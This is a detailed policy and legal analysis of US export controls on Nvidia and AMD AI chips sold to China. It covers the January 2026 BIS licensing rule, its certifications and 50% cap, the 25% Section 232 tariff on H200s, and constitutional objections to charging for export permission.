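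### Licensing a standard chip instead

The H200 is the same product that American companies buy, not a version weakened for China, and it is far more powerful than the H20. When BIS leaves a China-specific chip such as the H20 unrestricted, it relies for safety on the chip's limits, which apply even if a military laboratory obtains one. The H200 offers much less protection of this kind, so if BIS licenses it, safety depends on who receives the chips, how many they receive and whether they obey the licence conditions.

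A chip designed for China also carries more commercial risk than a standard one. After the April 2025 restrictions, Mobile World Live reported that the analyst Richard Windsor doubted Nvidia could sell the H20 in other markets because it was so slow. Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock outside China but still took a $4.5 billion charge. The H200 is a standard product, so Nvidia can offer any units it cannot ship to China to customers elsewhere.

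The January 2026 rule appears to favour standard chips so strongly that a chip made only for China could never qualify for case-by-case review, partly because the rule's summary includes a condition that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That condition is missing from the text that amends the regulations, so an applicant with a newer chip could argue that the binding text does not exclude it.

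The cap on exports is a more serious obstacle, because it is in the binding text. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to show that the total TPP they export to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total they have shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Both totals are for the same product, and the American total includes all shipments up to the date of the application. If Nvidia has shipped 200,000 units of a chip in the United States, it can export up to 100,000, but if it has shipped none there, it can't export any.

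A designer could try to meet the cap by also selling the weaker chip in the United States, but it would need two American sales for every Chinese one. That is hard when American buyers can buy the full-speed version. This approach might work for a cheap card with its own American market.

A chipmaker could also try to modify a standard chip slightly and count it as the same product. The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power, which suggests that a modified chip would be a new product with no American sales. But the rule also requires applicants to explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, and the testing laboratory need only confirm that the chips perform "at or below" the stated figures. BIS therefore seems to have expected some changes, but it didn't say how large they could be.

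The B30A would have failed on speed alone. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic gives it a TPP of roughly 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the version, so half a B300 would be well above the ceiling of 21,000.

A chip that needs a licence but does not qualify faces a presumption of denial, so approval is unlikely but still possible. The cap does not affect chips that need no licence. Nvidia can therefore still design a card for China that stays below both the 3A090 limits and the H20's memory and link speeds, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

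It is less clear whether the rule covers the H20. According to the rule's summary, the rule covers chips less advanced than the H200, but the H20 needs a licence because of a letter, and it is outside the control-list entries whose review policy the rule changed. If BIS did apply the cap to the H20, there would be almost no American sales to count, because the chip was made for China.

It is unclear whether Nvidia is planning another China-specific chip. The latest designs the Congressional Research Service describes are the RTX Pro 6000D and a related chip called the B30, which Nvidia was reportedly discussing with BIS in September 2025. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its November 2026 forecast, so it is evidently not counting on sales of a new chip in the next few months.

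### Compliance or evasion?

A company that sells a chip below the published limits to a permitted buyer, for a permitted use, has followed the rules. BIS responded to the H800 by changing the limits and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking them. By contrast, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling its tools to a Chinese military university that BIS had restricted, and paid about $213 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

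On 2 December 2023, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, warned at a defence forum in California that if a company redesigned a chip around an export-control cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would control the new chip the next day. On 11 December she said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, a remark that Becher quotes, as long as it held back the most powerful ones. The two statements are consistent if the test is what a chip lets the buyer do, but a designer cannot look that up in a regulation before spending money on a product.

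Critics see the published limits as a rough measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. They argue that the measure stops working once designers know the formula, because designers will look for the reductions that matter least to customers. The Congressional Research Service takes roughly this view. It discusses Nvidia's and AMD's chips for China among the "corporate workarounds" that gaps in the controls have allowed, because the chips fall just below the limits but still support AI development.

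The companies' defenders can reply that a limit is meant to define what companies may sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that it wanted its controls to be as focused as possible, and that it shared concerns about one-sided controls that put American products at a disadvantage. If BIS had wanted no American AI chips in China, it could have written a much broader rule. Huang has long made a broader argument, that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reports. His argument supports selling more to China, whether or not the chips are weaker.

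The charge of evasion fits the H800 much better than the H20. The H800 lost perhaps a tenth of its training speed and kept nearly everything that worried BIS. The H20 lost 85% of its TPP, the main thing BIS measured in 2023. Its datasheet disclosed its fast memory, which BIS's new limits did not cover. If the H20 was too useful to sell freely, the rule was more at fault than the design.

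## Making the application under the January 2026 rule

Until late 2025, the US let American companies sell China only AI accelerators that they had weakened. President Trump changed that policy on 8 December 2025, when he announced on social media that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could ship the H200, which it had not weakened, in return for a share of the revenue. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the offer was limited to "approved customers" and also covered AMD, Intel and other American makers of similar chips.

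*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the change. It argues that sales take money from Chinese competitors, fund American research into next-generation chips and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on US technology. It also quotes a critic, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said the sales risk "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance".

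BIS changed the regulations five weeks after the announcement, with a rule released on 13 January 2026 that took effect on 15 January. BIS tightened other controls in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster lists no change to the terms described here.

### Which applications qualify

BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, the shipment leaves from the United States, and the end user is in China or Macau. The applicant must also supply nine certifications.

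A presumption of denial still applies to:

- chips that reach or exceed either limit;
- reexports, including shipments straight from a factory in Taiwan;
- transfers within China, such as a licensed buyer reselling its H200s to another Chinese company;
- exports to other arms-embargoed countries, such as Russia and Iran;
- exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China;
- applications without the certifications, or at least a commitment to supply them before export.

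The end user's location therefore matters. Alibaba can buy H200s under case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai, but not for one in Singapore.

One sentence in the rule's preamble, the explanation that BIS publishes above the binding text, seems to contradict this. Read literally, it keeps the presumption of denial for every company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The binding text resolves the conflict by setting out the case-by-case route for end users in China and then applying the presumption of denial to "all other applications". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that case-by-case review applies if an application fits more than one policy.

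McGuire calls the location rule a "double-edged sword" in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. It stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but it also means that every licensed chip goes to China, where US officials are least able to monitor its use.

Applicants file through SNAP-R, the online licensing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS expected the rule to add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year across about 100 extra applications, or 17 minutes each. That may be enough to fill in a form, but it can't cover collecting the evidence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expected BIS to grant licences to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

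### The chip's specifications and American sales

In the first certification, the applicant tells BIS how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there, and gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The sales figure shows that the chip is really sold in the United States, and it is the basis for the cap on exports. The specifications prevent a manufacturer from sending China a faster chip under an old name.

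Only chips for use in the United States count. If an American cloud company buys H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, those chips don't raise the number that Nvidia can export to China.

A chip designer can easily find its own sales figures, though it may not know where every customer installed its chips. A server maker or distributor would have a harder time and would probably need Nvidia's or AMD's help, because the application must cover all American shipments of the chip, not just the applicant's own. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that the rule seems aimed at the major chip designers and that clarifications for resellers may follow.

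### Proving that American buyers will not wait

The second certification is meant to stop Chinese orders from taking chips away from American customers. According to McGuire, BIS borrowed heavily from the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress that would give American businesses priority in buying advanced chips.

The applicant must show that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its chips made with advanced manufacturing processes. An H200 sale to China could therefore fail the test by delaying a Blackwell order in Texas. The applicant must also show that the exports will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

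These claims are hard to support during a shortage. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Washington think tank, notes that TSMC makes the H200 with the same four-nanometre process and advanced packaging as the Blackwell line. TSMC's chief executive had said the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, which has about 60% of the world market for HBM, had sold its entire output through 2026, and Micron could meet only 50% to 66% of its main customers' demand.

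Chips already in stock are the easiest to certify, because selling them uses no new factory capacity. Around the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, while Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, according to The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. To fill all those orders, TSMC would have had to make about 1.3 million more on production lines that American customers also wanted.

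The rule lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account. If American customers usually wait nine months for a chip, a nine-month wait is arguably not a delay. That argument becomes easier to make the longer a shortage lasts.

Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm note, advises companies to keep production forecasts and figures on factory use, and to get written assurances from the factories. BIS would struggle to check these documents. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a think-tank memo, argues that BIS would need the factories' order books and internal messages to do so. Factories have no reason to report how they divide their capacity, although American customers have reason to complain if their orders are late.

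McGuire concludes that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original security concerns if BIS applied it loosely. BIS seems to have come closer to applying it loosely. It approved the export of more than 879,000 chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Although that total includes AMD's chips, it is well above Nvidia's reported stock, so BIS probably accepted the supply certification for at least some chips that TSMC had not yet made.

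### Working out the 50% cap

The applicant shows in the third certification that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of American shipments. BIS said the rule's conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from surpassing those of the United States.

The preamble describes the cap in terms of "product shipped", but the binding text bases it on total TPP. If American customers have received 1,000,000 units of a chip with a TPP of 16,000, their total TPP is 16 billion. The exporter can then send China chips totalling 8 billion TPP, or 500,000 units, the same number that a cap on units would allow.

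Counting units and counting TPP give different limits only if the chips sold to China and those sold in the US run at different speeds. If the exporter halved the speed of the chips for China, it could send 500,000 by counting units or 1,000,000 by counting TPP. But BIS would probably treat the slower version as a different product with its own cap. For an unmodified H200, both methods give the same limit.

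It matters much more whether the cap applies to each application or to all exports together. Suppose that, with the same American sales, Nvidia files three applications for 200,000 full-speed chips each. If the cap applies to each application, all three fall within it, and Nvidia could keep filing. If it applies to the running total, the third application takes that total 100,000 chips over the cap.

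The cap is better read as an overall total than as a separate limit for each licence. The binding text refers to aggregate TPP "exported to China or Macau" and does not mention individual licences. An exporter could also avoid a per-licence cap by splitting its order, so such a cap would hardly limit China's computing power. Morgan Lewis writes of aggregate shipments to China and Macau, and CNAS also treats the cap as an overall total. Covington (2026), however, writes of chips exported "under the license", which suggests a separate limit for each licence. BIS could have ruled out that reading by adding the words "under all licences".

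CNAS estimated the overall cap in January 2026. It assumed that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that 85% had gone to American users, which would allow 850,000 exports to China. Including AMD's MI325X raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. McGuire assumed that all 2 million had gone to American users and estimated a cap of about 1 million.

The 879,000 chips approved are very close to the CNAS estimate, although companies had asked to export 3.4 million. BIS may have applied one overall cap, but the match could also be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on a rough guess about American sales.

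The cap can grow because it is calculated from American sales up to the date of each application. IAPS expected it to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter, while CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. Each product also has its own cap. CNAS calculates that China could receive the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every eligible model, including the H100.

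Critics object mainly to the size of the cap. The 890,000 chips in the CNAS estimate would provide more than twice the computing power of the chips CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. McGuire worries more about the precedent, because the same formula applied to Blackwell chips could allow the sale of 2.5 million of Nvidia's much faster GB300s in 2027. CNAS accepts, however, that America's lead would widen if US computing power kept tripling each year while exports to China stayed fixed.

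The formula's main weakness is that it depends on how popular a chip was in America, which is a poor guide to how much computing power would be dangerous in China. The January rule also does not limit how many chips one company can buy. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials considered a limit of 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips per Chinese company, about half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted.

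Nor does the cap prohibit larger exports, because BIS can still approve an application that exceeds it.

### Vouching for the buyer

The fourth certification is meant to keep the chips away from China's armed forces. The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use. The applicant also confirms that no party to the sale is under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, and that no barred user will get remote access to the chips.

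The certification does not mention the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of what it considers Chinese military companies. A company on that list can therefore still be an eligible buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that BIS approved exports to two such companies, Alibaba and Tencent.

An exporter cannot identify military suppliers by ownership alone. CNAS cites research on companies that had won several AI contracts from China's armed forces. Nearly three-quarters of these companies were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

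A written promise from the buyer does not fully protect the exporter. Under the export rules, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement cases show that a buyer's promise does not outweigh other signs that it is false.

The fifth certification deals with customer screening. A military laboratory could rent time on H200s in a civilian data centre without owning one. The applicant must therefore obtain a description of how the buyer checks its customers and pass it to BIS. The preamble calls for "rigorous" checks, but the binding text requires only the description.

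For the sixth certification, the applicant lists the intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This lets BIS look for barred users before the chips leave. The list would be long for a large Chinese cloud company, because nearly all its customers are in China and the rule has no minimum size. The list would also go out of date whenever a new customer signed up, and the rule has no procedure for updating it.

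Barred users could also benefit from the chips by obtaining a model that someone else trained on them. The seventh certification addresses this risk when the buyer or user rents out computing infrastructure. The applicant must verify that this company will follow the military restrictions and will not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The company also must not transfer the weights of such a model (the numbers it learned in training) to any user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

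That last promise seems to conflict with how Chinese companies release their models. Alibaba rents out computing and has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it trained such a model on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to break the promise. A company that trains models but does not rent out infrastructure would not have to make the promise.

These questions about remote users departed from BIS's long-held position that renting out computing power is not in itself an export. Morgan Lewis suggested in January that BIS might be reconsidering that position, and in November 2026 BIS imposed limits on remote access.

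In the eighth certification, the applicant describes physical security at the buyer's site, so that BIS can judge the risk that someone will remove the chips. The rule sets no minimum standard, such as guards or regular stock checks. CNAS proposes that BIS require location-verification technology, which Nvidia has reportedly developed.

BIS has promised to check the certifications "routinely", using any methods it considers appropriate, and Congress was about to give it at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on the users and uses of these chips, according to Mayer Brown. But the exporter has to vouch for things that only the Chinese buyer knows, some of which have not happened yet. A second IAPS paper, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, argues that nobody outside China can confirm where the chips are or who uses them once they arrive.

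The same think tank's memo adds that BIS has little power over a buyer after delivery. An H200 has no remote off switch, and a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not care about losing future sales. But several large buyers received only about 10,000 each and had good reason to want more, so the threat of refusing the next licence was probably stronger than the memo predicted, at least until Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

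### When the government asks for more

An application that meets the nine requirements qualifies only for case-by-case review, and the agencies can attach further conditions to a licence. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the agencies agree on draft conditions and may then send them to the applicant. If the applicant suggests changes, the agencies must agree again.

The application to sell H200s to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got stuck at this point. By early February 2026, the US government had said it would approve the licence, but Nvidia had not accepted the draft condition on customer screening, according to The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*. Nvidia had welcomed Trump's decision as "a thoughtful balance", but now said conditions had to be "commercially practical". It described itself as an intermediary that could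 not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to comply with them.

Nvidia had a point, since only ByteDance could screen ByteDance's customers. But if the exporter can't commit to a condition, BIS has to rely on a foreign company over which it has much less power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing on 10 February that Nvidia must keep to the detailed terms, which his department had worked out with the State Department (Lahiri, 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*).

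### Testing by an American laboratory

The applicant confirms in the ninth certification that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory checks that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The review is meant to stop exporters from sending faster chips than BIS approved. The exporter must give BIS the laboratory's certificate before shipping.

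The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the test as a check on "performance and security", but the rule doesn't require a security test.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have the necessary expertise. No company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country may control it. It must not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party, or gain anything from the export except its fee.

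The test of independence has gaps. The binding text bars the laboratory from owning part of the exporter but does not expressly bar the reverse. The preamble is stricter and requires the laboratory to be free from "any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". Even a fully separate laboratory depends on the exporter for its fees, just as financial auditors depend on the companies they audit.

The preamble also lets the laboratory choose a representative sample from each batch to test, but sets no sample size. Suppose 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are faster than the licence allows. A random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, while a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The risk is probably small for the H200, because Nvidia sells the same model around the world and has little reason to disguise a faster one. Many observers think the test exists mainly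 to bring foreign-made chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% share.

BIS can revoke a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another qualified laboratory. The rule does not cancel licences BIS has already granted, but an exporter without a valid laboratory certificate can't ship. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to engage a laboratory early and run trial tests. Having a second laboratory ready would also make sense, since a problem with one customer's chips could hold up every other exporter that uses the same laboratory.

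## Paying the US government's share of the sale

A licensed H200 must pass through the United States for laboratory testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff when the chip arrives. The tariff is the government's second attempt to take a share of AI chip sales to China. The first was an informal demand in August 2025 for 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

### The 15% arrangement

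The Financial Times reported on 10 August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the 15% in return for export licences. President Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August, telling reporters that he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang had bargained him down. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, Fortune reported.

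In a statement quoted by Capital Brief (2025), Nvidia said that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. It also warned investors that any such request could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

It is unclear whether the government ever collected anything. The sums would have been small. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20s, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), so the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD reported $390 million of MI308 sales for the last quarter of 2025, and the government's share of that would have been about $58 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay.

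### From Taiwan to China by way of a US port

For the H200, the government used a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. President Trump ordered the tariff on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff and the new licensing policy for the H200 both took effect the next day.

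The proclamation does not mention China. It presents the tariff as a way to encourage chip production at home, because the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The tariff reaches sales to China because of the route the chips must take:

1. Nvidia ships the H200 from Taiwan to the United States, because a direct shipment to China would face a presumption of denial.
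2. The importer declares the chip to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and pays 25% of its customs value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to the Chinese buyer and cannot reclaim the duty.

An importer can avoid the duty in step 2 by showing that the chips are for an exempt use. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm note, explains that the exemptions depend on the importer's intended use of the product. They cover large data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civilian industry and the public sector, but only for use in the United States, so chips for a data centre in Shanghai do not qualify.

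Step 4 departs from normal customs practice. A company that imports goods and then exports them unused can usually recover 99% of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback. Without that clause, the government would have had to return nearly all the money as soon as the chips left for China.

The text of the tariff leaves a possible way to avoid the duty through foreign-trade zones, but in practice this seems to be unavailable, perhaps because of the terms of the licences. In these zones, located at American ports and airports, companies can store and handle foreign goods before formally importing them. Goods that leave a zone for another country normally owe no duty. Under CBP's *GUIDANCE* on the tariff, chips that enter a zone keep their 25% rate, but the duty falls due only "upon entry for consumption", which means formal entry into the American market. On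 a literal reading, a laboratory inside a zone could test H200s bound for China without anyone owing the duty. However, Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that any H200 shipped under the licences is subject to the tariff, because the licences require an inspection in the United States.

### Two narrow windows

The tariff applies only to computers and computer parts that contain a processor in one of two ranges. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and the second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The White House fact sheet named the two targeted chips, the H200 and the MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, another law firm note.

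The table checks those two chips and some close relatives against the ranges, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does the tariff apply? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H200, standard server version | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes, first range |
| Nvidia H200 NVL, plug-in card | 13,368 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
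| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes, second range |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The H100 and MI300X are slow enough for case-by-case review of a licence for China, but this tariff would not apply to them when they pass through the United States. It would also not apply to the H200 NVL, a version of the H200 that runs at a lower speed to save power. The government may not have intended to exempt the H200 NVL, since its fact sheet refers simply to the H200. A seller with a choice of models therefore has a financial reason to offer China one that falls outside both ranges.

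The tariff also covers any "article that contains" a listed chip. Customs could therefore charge 25% on the value of a whole server, including its ordinary processors, memory and case. An exporter pays less by importing only the accelerators and leaving the servers to be assembled in China.

### What happened after the July 2026 review

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to update the president by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips used in American data centres, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. It did not require the update to be made public, and the government had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

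By then officials were working on a broader tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that it would be "targeted" and spare companies that produce in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Seven weeks later the exemption for data centres was still under review, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, estimates that a 25% tariff on all chips and servers for American data centres would cost the country about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output.

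The exemption may matter less than its defenders suggest, at least while the two ranges stay as they are. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) credits it with letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. But many of those machines probably contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are too fast for either range, so they would have been free of the duty even without the exemption. Widening the ranges would affect American data centres more than changing the exemption would. Neither change would reduce the duty on an H200 going to China.

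### What one sale costs

At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per H200. The duty on that chip depends on its customs value, which may be much lower than the price.

To value imports, US customs law normally starts with the price paid when the goods are sold for export to the United States. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips, so that price could be what it pays them. This would leave out most of an H200's value, because the law does not add the cost of design work done in the United States. If the importer instead declares the price the Chinese buyer pays, the duty is a quarter of that price.

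Nvidia has not published the customs value it declares, so the table shows both cases. The production cost is an estimate based on Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, when the cost of revenue was 25% of revenue across the whole company. The percentage for the H200 alone could be higher or lower.

| Per H200 | Duty on the sale price | Duty on the production cost |
|---|---:|---:|
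| Price to the Chinese buyer | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Customs value | $27,000 | $6,760 |
| Duty at 25% | $6,750 | $1,690 |
| Duty as a share of the price | 25% | 6% |
| Left after duty and production cost | $13,490 | $18,550 |

Trump announced that the government would receive 25% of the sales, but a 25% tariff would raise that much only in the first case. On an order of 10,000 chips, the government would receive $67.5 million in the first case and about $17 million in the second.

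Nvidia bears the cost of the tariff. It told investors that it had been unable to pass any of it on to customers and did not expect to. To earn as much per chip as it would without the duty, Nvidia would have to raise the price to $36,000 in the first case. Prices in the Reuters report suggest why buyers would refuse. A module of eight H200s was about 1.5 million yuan from Nvidia and about 1.75 million from unlicensed sellers on the grey market. Passing on the full duty would raise Nvidia's price to 2 million yuan, which is more than the grey-market price.

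Nvidia also had reason to accept a lower margin. It had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, so even a heavily taxed sale recovered money it had written off.

The government gains less than the full duty because the duty reduces Nvidia's taxable profit. At the company's overall tax rate for that quarter, about 16.5%, a $6,750 duty would cut its income tax by about $1,100.

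### Is it a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The argument that the 15% arrangement violates this clause has three steps.

The first is that the ban is close to absolute. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government defended a tax on insurance policies bought from foreign insurers, including policies covering goods being exported. The Supreme Court held that the clause forbids taxing goods in export transit even when the tax does not single out exports. Such a tax is unconstitutional even if its rate is low or its purpose is worthy.

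The second step is that 15% of revenue is a tax, not a fee for a service. The government may charge exporters for services. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court allowed a small charge for stamps that identified tobacco as meant for export and so exempt from tax. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because that value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. Processing a licence for a $27,000 chip costs no more than for a $12,000 chip, so a percentage of revenue fails the same test.

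Third, the companies' consent does not remove the constitutional problem. The government's best argument is that nobody has a right to sell AI chips to China, and a company that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell. But the Supreme Court has often held that the government may not make a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional protection, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied that principle to a demand for money in return for a building permit.

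A separate objection is that ECRA, the statute behind the licensing system, forbids any fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (section 1756(c), codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). The government could argue that a payment for sales made under a licence comes later and is separate from the application. But if BIS will not grant the licence without a promise to pay, the payment is plainly connected with its consideration of the application. Congress also passed no other law authorising the 15%. Together, these objections make it hard to see how the arrangement could have survived in court.

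### How the tariff changes the argument

The tariff avoids most of these problems. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and Congress has given the president power over imports through Section 232. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging money, in that case fees on imported oil. The ECRA objection also becomes weak, because CBP collects the tariff under a different statute and a company whose application fails pays nothing.

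The Export Clause remains a legal risk for the H200 tariff. Older cases let the government tax goods that later go abroad if the tax is general. *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), for example, upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export. But in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Court said the clause also covers duties imposed "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". A critic can argue that the tariff fits this description because the president announced it as a share of sales to China, the licence requires the chip to enter the United States, most American uses are exempt, and the government keeps the money when the chip leaves.

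The government has two good replies. First, some American users do pay the duty, because the exemption for data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A large bank that imports H200s for a smaller site may well owe it. Second, an H200 made entirely in the United States could go to China duty-free, whereas a tax on exports would apply to it. Nvidia has no such H200 to sell, but the difference fits the proclamation's stated aim of encouraging domestic production.

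A court could also ask whether the tariff fits Section 232, since it is hard to explain how importing a chip threatens the United States when the chip only spends a few days in an American laboratory on its way to China. But judges have usually deferred to presidents on such findings, so a challenge under the Export Clause looks more promising. That challenge would weaken if the government ended the exemption for data centres, because the tariff would then look much more like an ordinary tax on imports.

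Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff because it pays the duty, but it depends on BIS for its licences. It did not mention a legal challenge when it explained the tariff to investors in August 2026, and it is not clear whether anyone else has brought one. An importer generally has two years to bring this kind of claim in the Court of International Trade, so Nvidia could wait until 2028 to sue for a refund.

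### Selling permission

The main policy objection is that a payment makes a security decision look like it is for sale. When the Financial Times reported the 15% deal, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, asked whether Lockheed Martin would next be allowed to sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15% commission. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and a company selling a safe chip should not have to pay for permission. Trump's account of haggling over the rate strengthened the objection, because he described a discussion about price rather than risk.

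Defenders of a charge can answer that many sales are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A licence lets a company sell in a market that the government has closed to others, so part of the profit comes from the government's decision. Governments routinely charge for valuable rights, such as drilling for oil on public land or using radio frequencies. A charge also makes a sale to China less profitable than a sale at the same price to an exempt American buyer, which gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first.

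That defence would be more convincing if the charge had been designed for the purpose. The government prices oil leases and radio frequencies under published laws, often by auction. The chip tariff is 25% on an H200 and zero on an H100, which has the same TPP, so its rates do not follow risk. The revenue does not pay for inspections in China either.

The government's share is too small to be a strong motive for approving sales. According to Nvidia, licensed H200s made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Even if customs had charged the duty on their full price, the government would have received less than $225 million, which is tiny relative to the federal budget. The larger drawback is probably diplomatic. The United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chip-making equipment to China,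 and those companies have lost business as a result. That request is harder to defend when Washington approves its own companies' sales and takes a share of the proceeds.

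## Deciding which sales to approve

BIS issues the licence, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can each review an application first. Defense concentrates on military uses, State on foreign policy and Energy on nuclear weapons work, which relies heavily on supercomputers. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out how BIS and the three departments settle disagreements, and the EAR contain the same procedure.

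### Deadlines and disagreements

If all the departments agree, BIS carries out their decision. If they disagree, the case goes through the escalation stages below. A department that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

| Stage | Who decides or advises | Days allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Departmental review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 |
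| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the others | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
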